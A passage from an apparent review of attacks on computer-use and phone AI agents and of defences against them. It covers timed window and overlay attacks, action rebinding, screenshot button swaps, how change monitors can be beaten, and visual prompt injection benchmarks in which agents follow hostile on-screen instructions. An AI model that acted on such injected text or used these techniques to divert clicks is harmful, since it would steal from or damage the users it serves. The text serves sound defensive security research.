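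These results are better evidence of how common the race is than of how much damage it does, because Jiang and colleagues counted a failure as soon as the action no longer matched the page and did not score any later harm. In the Yahoo Finance case, the agent fails if it reports a share price that has changed by the time it answers, an error that a person reading the price aloud could also make. In the expiry cases, the agent wastes time on failed logins, but nobody gains control of its clicks. The ticket case is more serious because the agent spends more than the user allowed. But the benchmark's purchase page does not show the new price, so an agent could not detect the change by checking the total before paying.

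A page's owner could make "Continue reading" start a subscription without changing the page after the screenshot. Waiting until after the screenshot helps the owner evade inspection, because the image that the agent or a filter examines shows the page before the deceptive change. Advertisers stand to gain more from this timing, since someone who controls only a slot that loads late can receive a click that the agent meant for the publisher's own link.

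### Three attacks on the desktop

Xu tried three ways of changing a desktop one second after the screenshot. The first opened a new window, which either filled the screen, showed a banner in the corner or imitated a security dialog. The second raised a small window over the button that the agent was about to press. An attacker's program had prepared this window in advance and kept it invisible until then. The third switched on a transparent layer over a checkout page. The layer looked no different from the page beneath it, but a click on it sent the order form to the attacker's address. The success rates without a defence, in per cent of 45 trials each, were:

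| Attack | What counts as success | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window filling the screen | The click lands in the window | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Small window over the button | The window receives the click | 100 | 57.8 | 0 |
| Transparent page layer | The form goes to the attacker | 100 | 91.1 | 100 |

The corner banner never diverted Claude's click, because it appeared far from the button, and the fake dialog didn't divert it either.

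The window-filling attack may not always have been a race. Xu writes that the new window appears one second after the screenshot, but his comparison of the attacks lists it as visible in the screenshot. Claude also reported that the fake dialog prevented it from proceeding, which suggests that it had seen the dialog. The small window and the transparent layer are better evidence of a race, since in both cases the screenshot showed only the legitimate page.

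Xu's abstract highlights the 100% for the small window, but that figure depends on where he put the window. It was 210 pixels wide and 80 high, and it covered the spot where Claude clicked, 247 pixels below the top of the screen. Its lower edge was at 295 pixels, and GPT-4o usually clicked between about 290 and 350, so only some of its clicks landed inside. Qwen3.6-plus clicked between about 300 and 316 and missed the window every time, by as little as 5 pixels.

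Qwen's 0% therefore does not show that it resists the attack. Xu expects that an attacker who moved the window to suit each model would again succeed almost every time. He did not test this, but the two attacks that need no aiming support his expectation, since they worked on GPT-4o and Qwen in 91% to 100% of trials. The paper does not report whether those two models' clicks would have hit the real button without an attack. If the button ended above a height of 290, they would have missed it even then.

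The 45 trials are also narrow in scope, since they all use the same checkout page and the same button. Xu describes them as three tasks with 15 trials each, but the tasks differ only in the text on the attacker's window, which the agent never sees before it clicks. A pilot test against icons in the desktop's dock failed completely because the system always draws the dock above ordinary windows. Xu also presents a benchmark of 50 scenarios, including email, system settings and administrator prompts, but he reports results only from the checkout page and three simple tasks.

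### What the desktop attacker gains

Xu calls the attacker unprivileged because the attack needs no administrator rights, but it is hard to see what an attacker whose program is already running in the user's session gains by diverting a click.

In the small-window attack, the click lands on a window that belongs to the attacker's own program. Even if the window is labelled "Confirm Transfer", clicking it can only start code that the attacker could have run without the click. The agent in these tests sends its clicks through an ordinary automation library that needs no special rights, so a hostile program in the same session could probably press the shop's real buttons itself. The transparent layer also gives the attacker little that is new, because an attacker who can insert it, for example through a malicious browser extension, can already redirect the form when a human customer presses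 the button.

The attack does help hide malware. The agent reports that it clicked "Place Order", and its reasoning is sound, so an investigator may blame a faulty website or a careless agent before looking for malware. The attack could be more useful on a system that lets programs draw windows but stops them from clicking in other programs. There, an attacker could bring another program's window under the agent's click to get around that restriction. Xu did not test such a desktop, but phones work this way.

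### Action rebinding on Android

In *Zero-Permission Manipulation*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on Android phones and called it action rebinding. The paper is an earlier version of *Mind the Gap*, so the two titles refer to one study.

An agent can tap the wrong button by accident if the screen changes before it acts. For example, if a call comes in just as the agent is about to send a message, its tap on "Send" may answer the phone instead. An attacker can cause the same kind of error deliberately. In one example, the user asks the agent to write a note in a notes app that the attacker has modified. The agent takes a screenshot that shows the button for a new note. While the model is processing the screenshot, the notes app opens a shopping app whose "Purchase" button is in the same place, and the agent's tap buys the product.

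The notes app could not have pressed that button itself, but Android lets it open the shopping app, which puts the button where the agent is about to tap. The average gap between screenshot and tap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds across the five agents for which Qian and colleagues report it. The gap was fairly stable for each agent, so an attacker who has rehearsed on a similar phone can time the switch.

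The paper reports a 100% success rate for single taps on all six agents tested. The full set of 15 tasks also included attacks with several steps. Mobile-Agent-v3 and Droidrun carried out all 15 tasks for the attacker, and AppAgent carried out the fewest, 10. The tasks included sending a text message, installing an app, sharing a photo and buying something online. The paper marks each task only as a success or a failure and doesn't give the number of attempts.

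The 100% figure probably covers only cases in which the agent made the expected tap. The attack cannot work without that tap, which the agents made in 87.5% to 100% of trials in a separate reliability test with eight decoy screens.

A diverted tap leaves the agent in the wrong app, so an attack with several steps also requires the agent to return to the original app before the attacker can prepare the next tap. Agents usually do return, and three always did in the reliability test, but AutoGLM and mobile-use did so in only 45.7% of trials. If AutoGLM made the expected tap 90% of the time and all these events were independent, an attack needing three taps and two returns would succeed in about 15% of attempts (0.9³ × 0.457²).

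Qian and colleagues made the attack more likely to work by placing a notification where the agent would tap to go back. This makes the "zero-permission" label less accurate, because the app needs permission to post notifications. Their threat model treats that permission as a standard request, but one of the four security scanners they tried flagged it as dangerous. None of the 67 engines on VirusTotal or the 48 on VirSCAN flagged the app. It contains little for them to detect because the harm arises only when an agent taps at the wrong moment.

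Confirmation dialogs stopped the basic attack in 59 of 60 trials. When a diverted tap led to a question such as whether to delete all selected files, the agents refused because the question had nothing to do with their task. Qian and colleagues then changed the text on the attacker's own screen so that deleting files seemed a natural next step. The agents confirmed in 34 of 60 trials, with rates from 30% for Mobile-Agent-v3 and AppAgent to 100% for AutoGLM. In this version, the attacker's text misleads the agent into accepting a dialog it can see, much as a fake security check in a pop-up does. This is an exception to the paper's general claim that action rebinding leaves the agent's reasoning intact.

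Restricting an agent to a list of approved apps did not help. The agent treated the unexpected app as an error and reopened the attacker's app by the most direct route, which made the next step easier. The restriction also can't stop the first tap, which lands before the agent looks at the screen again. Qian and colleagues illustrate this with an agent's log and don't report how often it happens.

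Their choice of target apps favours the attacker, since these apps keep their place when another app covers them. A person holding the phone would also see a strange app open. Even so, this is the most convincing of the three settings, because the attacker gets something the operating system would otherwise refuse.

### Watching the page while the agent thinks

Jiang and colleagues' defence looks for changes during the gap. It works in four steps:

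1. When the agent observes the page, a monitor starts listening for changes.
2. While the model is choosing an action, the browser notifies the monitor when elements appear, disappear or change size, and when text or important attributes such as a link's address change. The monitor tries to ignore cosmetic changes such as a new background colour.
3. Just before the action, the monitor checks its record.
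4. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor cancels it and alerts the user.

OpenAI's sample agent had failed all 14 DynWeb cases. With the monitor added, the race did not succeed in any of the ten runs of each case. Telling the agent in the system prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, since a warning does not give the model a newer view of the page. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per action.

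The fall from 100% to 0% is less impressive than it sounds, because every test case contains a change and the monitor stops the agent whenever it notices one. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many tasks the protected agent completed. They acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and live widgets can trigger needless alerts, but did not measure how often. On a page with a rotating banner, the monitor might stop nearly every click. A hostile page could also keep the agent stuck by changing constantly, without ever misdirecting a click.

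The monitor cannot see everything. It follows changes inside frames from the same site, but not inside those from other sites, where many advertisements come from. It also leaves about 0.13 seconds between its last check and the click. To attack in that interval, a page must change after the check, so its owner has to guess when the model will finish. If the model's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and the interval lasts w seconds, the best possible chance of success is

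p = w / (b − a), as long as w is shorter than b − a.

The agent took between 10 and 15 seconds, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In practice the attack succeeded less often, in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page always changed after 13 seconds and in 3 of 1,000 when the moment was random. The protection depends partly on the agent's timing being unpredictable. If an agent's thinking time varied by only one second, the same formula would give 13%.

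### Comparing two screenshots before the click

Page monitoring cannot see a desktop window that covers the browser. Xu's defence therefore takes a second screenshot immediately before the click and compares it with the first:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click in both screenshots, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. A score below 0.92 cancels the click.
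2. It compares the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have clearly changed.
3. It compares the lists of open windows and cancels the click if a new window has a word such as "security" or "alert" in its title.
4. If nothing has triggered, the click goes ahead.

The checks took less than 0.1 seconds. With Claude, they stopped the attack in all 135 trials in which a new window appeared and all 45 in which the small window rose over the button. Only the first check caught the small window. The window was too small and too close to the click for the second check, and the third missed it because the attacker had opened it before the first screenshot. With Qwen3.6-plus, the defence missed one window that filled the screen, because the model took 35.2 seconds and the test software removed the window after 30.

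Half of the 180 interceptions with Claude involved the corner banner or the fake dialog, neither of which had ever diverted a click. A corner banner is hard to tell from an ordinary notification, and the agent's click would have landed on the right button, so stopping the click is closer to a false alarm than a success. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the 0.2% threshold is about 4,100 pixels, the area of a square icon 64 pixels wide, so a playing video or a changing advertisement could easily exceed it.

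Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker. Thirty trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%, and they were run on a desktop with little else going on, so they don't cover busy screens. The margins may also be narrower than the paper states. It describes the threshold of 0.92 as at least 0.28 above the highest score from any attack, but later gives scores of up to 0.89 for the small window.

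The defence failed against the transparent page layer. It stopped one of 45 trials with Claude, and only because an unrelated browser animation changed enough pixels. The two screenshots were otherwise identical, so comparing pixels could not have revealed the layer at any threshold. Xu suggests also checking the page's underlying structure. Jiang and colleagues' monitor does this and might detect a layer being switched on, but neither Xu nor Jiang and colleagues tested the two checks together. Neither defence would detect a layer that was already there when the agent took its first screenshot, because nothing would change afterwards.

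Liu and colleagues check whether the click makes sense rather than whether the screen has changed. Their program takes about 14 milliseconds to classify the image around the click and the agent's stated reason, using examples prepared for each deployment. Xu objects that somebody has to maintain those examples, and that the method tests whether the agent identified the right target, not whether the target is still there when the click arrives.

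### After a check fails

Both change detectors cancel the click, which leaves the task unfinished. The obvious next step is to run the model again on a new screenshot, but the screen can change again while the model is thinking. Chen and Wang compared this with two alternatives: keeping the original action, and updating only its position or text from the latest screenshot. With Qwen3.8-27B, the success rates over 100 trials, in per cent, were:

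| What changes | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves a button | 0 | not reported | 100 |

At the lowest speed in the table, the original click would always have hit the balloon, but running the model again more than doubled the delay, and the new click always missed. Running the model again works when the screen changes once and then stops, as when a page finishes loading. If the page keeps changing, an agent that reruns the model after each alarm may never click.

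Updating an action took about a thousandth of a second, because it did not involve the model. However, Chen and Wang wrote the updates for each task and built in what to look for, so a general agent would need some other way of finding its target again. An update also assumes that the original decision is still right. In one task, a trading signal reversed, so the agent had to make a new decision rather than find a new position. Chen and Wang did not test the method against an attacker, who could perhaps exploit it by hiding the real button and showing a look-alike elsewhere.

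Jiang and colleagues argue that closing the gap completely will require help from the browser. It could briefly freeze a small part of the page, or accept a click with a condition attached, such as the identity and position of the intended element, and carry it out only if the condition still holds. Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, already has something close to the second idea in its code for agents. Just before an action, the browser checks that the live page still matches the page content it stored at the agent's last observation. A check inside the browser may leave less time for a change than one run by an outside program, but one cannot tell from the code alone how long the remaining gap is or how often the check blocks a legitimate click.

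## Hidden overlays and altered screenshots

An agent can also click the wrong element on a screen that never changes, because its screenshot doesn't match the real interface. A transparent window may already cover the button when the agent takes the screenshot, or a compromised program may alter the screenshot before the model receives it.

### Clickjacking and tapjacking

Attackers used hidden layers against people long before computer-use agents existed. In clickjacking, a malicious web page loads a real site in an invisible frame and places it over bait, such as a button that seems to start a video. A visitor who tries to click the bait instead clicks on the real site, where they may be logged in.

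Tapjacking is the equivalent on phones. Lim (2015), in *Android Tapjacking Vulnerability*, covered the Google Play store with a toast, a short notice that Android draws over other apps. Taps passed through the toast to the store, so a user who tapped pictures placed over the "Install" and "Accept" buttons unknowingly installed an app. The attacking app needed no permissions, but the one it installed could have many. Lim judged the attack impractical, partly because a person had to tap two or three precise spots in order. An agent taps more precisely than a person, but it would first have to be tricked into tapping the pictures.

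A website can tell the browser not to display it inside another site's page. The browser applies this rule when it loads the page, so the rule should work whether a person or an agent clicks. The rule doesn't stop a layer inside the site's own page, such as the transparent one that Xu switched on over a checkout form.

Android apps can turn on the filterTouchesWhenObscured setting, which makes them ignore taps that arrive while another window covers them. Since Android 12, the system has also blocked most taps that pass through another app's opaque window. Both measures protect the app underneath from receiving a tap meant for the covering window. They don't help if the covering window keeps the tap, because the tap never reaches the app underneath.

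### Transparent windows on phones

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a covering window of this kind against nine Android agents in *From Assistants to Adversaries*. Five were research frameworks running on GPT-4o, and four were commercial assistants, which the paper calls Agent-A to Agent-D. The attack requires a harmless-looking app on the phone that the user has allowed to draw over other apps. Just before the agent taps a button such as "Send", the app lays a fully transparent window over it. The window receives the tap and opens the attacker's page. Timing matters less than in attacks that change what is visible after the screenshot, because the transparent window would not show in a new screenshot.

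Wu and colleagues also tested two other attacks. In one, a floating window added entries to the view tree, Android's structured list of what is on the screen. In the other, the attacker drew a fake button near the real one. The table shows how many of ten tasks each attack disrupted or diverted:

| Agent | Transparent window | Interference with the element list | Fake button |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDroid | 10 | 10 | 4 |
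| DroidBot-GPT | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| AppAgent | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Mobile-Agent | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Agent-A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent-B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent-C | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent-D, reading screenshots | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Agent-D, reading the element list | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The transparent window worked every time on seven agents and never on the other two, Agent-A and Agent-B. Wu and colleagues don't explain why these two resisted, and their introduction incorrectly states that every tested agent failed to defend against the attack. With only ten trials per agent, ten successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

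The window caught all the taps made by Agent-C and Agent-D, even though both act through Android's accessibility service. That service can activate a button directly, without touching a position on the screen, which might let an agent avoid the window. But it can also simulate touches at a position, and the two agents may use it that way.

Wu and colleagues scored interference with the element list differently, counting an attack as successful if the agent clicked the wrong item, couldn't find the button or gave up. The attack therefore mostly stops agents from working and gives the attacker little control over them. Mobile-Agent and Mobile-Agent-v2 were immune because they read only the screenshot.

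Relying on screenshots made Agent-D less vulnerable to interference with the list but more vulnerable to fake buttons. Wu and colleagues recommend checking screenshots against the list, which could expose a fake button or a distorted list. It would not expose the transparent window, which they designed to be invisible in screenshots and to leave the list unchanged.

The researchers also tested defences. They changed Mobile-Agent-v2 so that it tied each action to an element in the list and on the screen, compared on-screen text more strictly with the user's instruction, and checked the screen again before acting. The transparent window's success rate fell from ten out of ten to zero, and the fake button's from nine to two. The result for the window is puzzling because neither the element list nor the screen reveals it, and the paper doesn't explain which change stopped it. The paper also doesn't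 report how many ordinary tasks the protected agent could still complete.

As with Xu's small window on the desktop, a diverted tap gives the attacker little by itself, and the danger comes from what the agent does next. When Mobile-Agent-v2 tried to confirm a bank transfer in one demonstration, its tap opened the attacker's page, where text induced it to enter the user's bank password. The attack needed hostile instructions as well as the overlay, and Wu and colleagues assumed that the agent kept the password in its memory.

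### The confused deputy and its visual version

The computer scientist Norm Hardy described a related problem in 1988 and called it the confused deputy. A program has permissions that its user lacks, and the user gets it to use them on the wrong object. Suppose a compiler is allowed to write to a company's billing file, but its users are not. A user names the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The operating system allows this because the compiler has permission. One remedy is to make the user supply the permission along with the file's name, so the compiler can write only where the user could.

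*Visual Confused Deputy*, by Liu and colleagues, applies Hardy's idea of the confused deputy to computer-use agents. An agent working in a user's account has the authority to press any button there, but it relies on a screenshot to know which button lies at a coordinate. If the screenshot is wrong, or the agent misreads it, the agent uses its authority to do something it would not have approved. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here, because a pair of coordinates carries no permission of its own.

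Liu and colleagues' definition also covers ordinary misclicks, which fit the comparison less well because nobody with less authority benefits from them. An accidental click on "Delete" can do as much damage as a deliberate one, but the rate of accidents doesn't measure how well an attack would work.

### Swapping two buttons

The demonstration uses a mock dashboard for a company's security team. One button acknowledges an alert, and another resets an administrator's credentials. The attacker controls the runtime and swaps the two buttons' images in the screenshot before the model receives it. To acknowledge the alert, the model would click where that label appears in the screenshot, but the reset button is at that position on the real screen. Because the altered screenshot consists of genuine parts of the interface, it has no unusual pixels that would reveal the change.

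In the demonstration, a script rather than a model clicked the real position of the reset button, and a confirmation dialog opened. This shows where the misled click would land, but not that an agent would complete the reset. The model could notice the dialog in the next screenshot and cancel, unless the attacker altered that screenshot too. More accurate models would be no safer from the swap itself, since they would click the false position more reliably.

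Liu and colleagues call the result privilege escalation, but the attacker gains no new privileges, since the runtime could press the reset button itself. The deception only helps hide the attack, and only if someone other than the runtime keeps records. For example, the model's provider might store the altered screenshot next to the click the model requested, and the click would match the screenshot. If the runtime kept the only log, it could write a false one. Liu and colleagues note that investigators could discover the swap only by comparing the stored screenshot with a genuine one taken directly from the display.

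The swap would give real power to a weaker attacker who can alter screenshots but can't send clicks. A malicious tool that only resizes or compresses images might have this limited access. The paper doesn't test this case, although it would make a stronger argument than a fully compromised runtime does.

### How often agents miss

Liu and colleagues argue that the swap would pass for a routine mistake because 56.7% of agents' actions miss their intended target. They attribute the figure to *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which agents can operate the screen or call software tools directly.

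Jia and colleagues report the share of tasks completed, how often agents succeeded while making the right choice about using tools, and the average number of steps, but the benchmark doesn't measure missed clicks. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of tasks when it had tools and up to 50 steps, and failed the other 56.7%. Liu and colleagues appear to have mistaken this failure rate for a click error rate.

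Click accuracy and task completion rates can differ widely. If an agent hit its target only 43.3% of the time and could not recover from errors, it would complete a ten-click task in about 0.02% of attempts (0.433¹⁰). An agent can also click perfectly and still fail. In *OSWorld2.0*, a newer benchmark of long tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed only 20.6% of tasks. The failures came mainly from losing track of constraints, missing new information and skipping checks, rather than from poor basic control of the interface. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page lists a score of 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0, which may include credit for partly completed tasks.

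Grounding tests give a better estimate of how often agents miss their targets. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a model receives a screenshot of professional software and a description of one element, and it scores a hit if the point it chooses falls inside that element. Liu and colleagues cite scores of 0.8% for GPT-4o and 43.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and they expect grounding errors to persist for the foreseeable future.

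Scores have risen steeply since those models. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady, 2026) cites reported scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens, a method that chooses which parts of the screen to enlarge. The paper's own combination of specialised models reaches 85.3%.

Smaller models do much worse on professional software than on ordinary screens. The largest model in *Seg2Click* (2026), with nine billion parameters, scores 94.1% on ScreenSpot-v2, which has simpler interfaces, but 55.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests professional software. The model in *GroundAnything* (2026) scores 95.6% and 76.0% on the same two tests. Tiny icons in design software are especially difficult. Qwen3-VL found 14.1% of them when it looked at the screen once, and 40.6% with the inspection method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026). *GroundAnything*'s model found 71.9%.

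Agents still misclick often enough to matter, but even on demanding screens a leading model misses far less often than Liu and colleagues assume. A miss may also land on empty background or a harmless neighbouring element. An agent that resets an administrator's credentials while acknowledging an alert would therefore look more suspicious than the 56.7% figure implies.

Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady also found a way to flag likely mistakes that no attacker caused. Their system locates the element on the full screenshot, then again on an enlarged part of it, and consults another model if the two positions differ by more than 1% of the screen's width or height. The first model was wrong in 40.3% of the 390 cases where its positions differed this much, compared with 9.8% of the 1,191 where they didn't. This check would not reveal a swapped button, because both views come from the same altered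 screenshot.

### Checking the target and the reason separately

Liu and colleagues propose a separate program that inspects each click before it takes effect. The program crops a 100-by-100-pixel square around the click and compares it with example pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. It also compares the agent's stated reason with example sentences describing safe and dangerous actions. It blocks the click if the most similar picture shows a restricted button or the most similar sentence describes a dangerous action.

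On the mock dashboard, the program allowed all three legitimate clicks and blocked all five that targeted the reset button. In two of the blocked cases, the stated reason for the click was innocent and only the screenshot showed the danger. This protection depends on an unaltered screenshot, but the paper doesn't specify who supplies it, even though it treats the runtime as untrusted. If the runtime does, the checker would receive the same altered image as the model and approve the click.

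A trustworthy checker would have to take its own screenshots. It would also have to control how clicks are delivered, since a hostile runtime could otherwise bypass it. Even then, it would probably miss Wu and colleagues' transparent window, because a genuine screenshot still shows the legitimate button.

The main test used 260 real screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, covering 26 professional applications. Liu and colleagues simulated one correct click and three wrong ones for each screenshot. The best version of the checker blocked 87.4% of the 780 wrong clicks (recall) and allowed 88.8% of the 260 correct ones (specificity). Real mistakes may be harder to catch, since agents often confuse elements that look alike.

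The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where most clicks are correct. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 clicks and 5% of them are wrong. At the measured rates, the checker would block about 44 wrong clicks and 106 correct ones, so most interruptions would be unnecessary. If false alarms were independent, a task of 20 correct clicks would run without interruption only about 9% of the time (0.888²⁰).

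When a dangerous button looks ordinary, the checker needs the agent's reason for clicking it. In a test with 20 grey buttons labelled "Send", "Confirm" and the like, the checker caught none of the ten dangerous clicks from the picture but all ten from the reason. But those reasons openly described the harm, such as sending stolen keys to an outside server. An agent deceived by a swapped button would give an innocent reason, so if the dangerous button were also plain grey, the click would probably pass both checks.

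Another test recreated 13 situations from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer use. The checker blocked all seven harmful clicks, but only one of them involved a mismatch between what the agent intended and what it clicked. It blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous. It also blocked two of the six safe clicks, one that sent a legitimate email and one that deleted files at the user's request. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same button can serve a harmful or harmless purpose, and that a picture of the button alone is not enough to tell which.

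The checker also evaluates each click in isolation. An agent could open a confidential file, copy its contents into a message and send it to a stranger, and each click might resemble a permitted one. The checker doesn't analyze typed text either, so it would miss a harmful terminal command or a wrong recipient. Liu and colleagues leave assessing whole sequences to future work and suggest asking a person to confirm actions that cannot be undone.

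## From a diverted click to completed harm

Most of the attacks described so far succeed when the agent clicks in the wrong place. But stealing a file or taking over an account usually requires the agent to carry out several steps in the right order. In visual prompt injection, the attacker tries to make the agent do this by putting instructions on the screen for a whole task the user never requested, such as finding a file of bank details and copying its contents into a web form.

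Pop-up injection aims only to get the agent to click, which is a smaller goal than getting it to carry out a longer task. Zhang and colleagues reported an 86% success rate for pop-ups, based on clicks that had no consequences. The two attacks can look identical, since a pop-up may also contain instructions for such a task, but the attacker's goals differ, so studies have to measure different outcomes.

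### Five conditions for harm

An injected instruction leads to harm only if all of the following hold:

1. The agent comes across the attacker's content while working for the user.
2. It takes the content as an instruction, not as information about the page.
3. It starts on the attacker's task.
4. It has the permissions and the skill to finish.
5. No person or safety check stops it in time.

If an agent meets each of five conditions in 80% of the cases where it met the previous one, the attacker gets the full result in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of cases. A study that stopped counting at the third condition would report 51%. The fall was steeper with the AgentHijack image patches. The model wrote the attacker's command in 84.5% of cases, but the computer changed as intended in 20.3%.

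### Hostile instructions on five platforms

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 cases built on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The attacker's instructions appear in a pop-up on the first three and in a message or email on the other two. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or the agent's design. The user asks for something ordinary, such as the cheapest pair of glasses, and leaves the agent unsupervised. The attacker's tasks include uploading a private file and then deleting it, running commands, and sending personal data to a stranger.

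Computer-use agents with access to files and a terminal ran 219 of the cases. They used Anthropic's agent software with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Browser-use agents ran the other 87, in which the private files were in a Google Drive account. These agents used the Browser Use framework with one of six models.

Three language models read the log of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had finished. On 100 logs that people had also labelled, the majority vote was right about attempts 98% of the time and about completion 95% of the time. Errors of that size matter little for a rate near 50%, but they could account for much of a rate near 4%. The table shows the percentage of cases attempted and then completed, averaged over three runs, for four of the eight agents:

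| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser use | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |

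The paper's abstract gives success rates of up to 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser-use agents, which are the highest rates on any single platform. The 51% comes from only 13 cases, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Messenger. On Amazon, Booking and BBC, that model was more cautious than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If every case counts equally, the computer-use agents completed about 13% of attacks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 30% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The browser-use agents completed about 75% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 81% with GPT-5.

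An attack can do damage even if the agent doesn't complete it. Some agents uploaded the private file and then failed to delete it, which counts as a failed attack even though the attacker already has the file.

### Why the browser-use agents did worse

Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic's training against injected instructions and to a protective layer in its agent software. The protective layer might explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so much worse as a browser-use agent, but the training cannot, because both rows use the same model. However, the two kinds of agent also ran different cases. On the shopping, hotel and news sites, a browser-use agent only had to fill in a form from a Drive file and then sometimes edit or delete the file, while many computer-use cases involved running commands or following further instructions on the user's machine.

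The order is reversed on Messenger, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 46.2% of attacks as a computer-use agent and 16.7% as a browser-use agent. This is hard to reconcile with a protective layer that works everywhere. The results are therefore weak evidence that browser-use agents are easier to attack in general.

The user's request also greatly affected how often the agent attempted the attacker's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 96.7% of trials when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. An agent replying to emails already has to send messages as part of its task, so an instruction to send one more is consistent with what it is doing. This may also partly explain why the computer-use agents resisted most often on the BBC site, where the user had asked for a news summary.

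Agents also differed in how they resisted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet explicitly recognised the attack in 64.4% of cases on Booking, compared with 16.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Email, both recognised it in fewer than 16% of cases.

### Posts and comments on trusted sites

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker with much less control than one who can draw a pop-up on Amazon's pages. This attacker has an ordinary account on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and can only write posts, issues and comments. The 21 attacker goals include deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as a co-owner and changing the email address on the user's account. Combining each goal with two user requests and two styles of injection gives 84 tests.

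To count attempts, GPT-4o read each log and judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's goal. To count completed attacks, a program checked the website's final state for the change the attacker wanted. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates of both, starting on the attacker's task in 72 of the 84 tests (85.7%) and completing it in 14 (16.7%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working from screenshots, started on the task in 53.6% of tests and completed it in three (3.6%). Across all agents and settings, attempt rates ranged from about 17% to 86% and completion rates from 0% to 17%.

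Later papers sometimes conflate diverting an agent with completing the attack. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives WASP's attack success rates as 16% to 86%, although no agent in WASP completed more than 17% of the attacks.

Evtimov and colleagues call the gap between a diverted click and completed harm "security through incompetence". They examined GPT-4o's runs by hand and found that nearly half of its first actions after reading the hostile text served the attacker. The agent then sometimes returned to the user's task, but it often clicked unrelated elements, even while its reasoning still described the attacker's goal.

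Part of the gap between diversion and completed harm may arise because the agent can't see the attacker's goal, not because it lacks skill. In one style of injection, the goal was written inside the web address of a link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was diverted by 81.0% of these injections but completed the attacker's goal in none. When the goal was in plain text, it was diverted by 26.2% and completed 7.1%. The researchers suggest that an agent working from screenshots may not see the full address. If so, it followed the link without reading the goal, and a more skilful agent given the same screenshot would also have failed.

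The main tests also let the attacker name the user's request in the hostile text. When the attacker had to use generic text instead, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the attack fell from 50.0% to 32.1%, and the rate at which it completed the attack fell from 3.6% to zero. In both conditions, the system prompt warned the model about injected instructions.

### From a web page to the user's own computer

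*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) connects copies of websites to a virtual Ubuntu desktop, so that text on a web page could lead to damage on the user's machine. The attacker can write a forum comment, send a chat message or edit a shared document. The user asks the agent to install software, change a setting or set up a project using instructions posted there, and the attacker's text presents the harmful command as a necessary step. The 864 tests combine nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals, with four variants of each pair. The attacker doesn't see the user's request, but Liao, Jones and colleagues assume that it matches the topic the attacker prepared for.

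In the main experiment, the agent starts on the page that contains the hostile text, so it always meets the first condition. A program checks whether the harm occurred. GPT-4o judges whether the agent attempted it, and an agent that only says it will follow the instruction counts as an attempt. Each test ran three times and counted as a success if at least one run succeeded. The paper also gives the share of tests with at least two successes and the share with three. The last column shows the mean of all three shares, which is the success rate of a single run. All figures are percentages.

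| Agent | Attempted in any of three runs | Completed in any of three runs | Completed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 66.2 | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4 | 42.9 | 32.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4 | 31.2 | 21.0 |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8 | 30.9 | 17.8 |
| Operator, user stops it at every warning | 14.1 | 7.6 | 2.9 |

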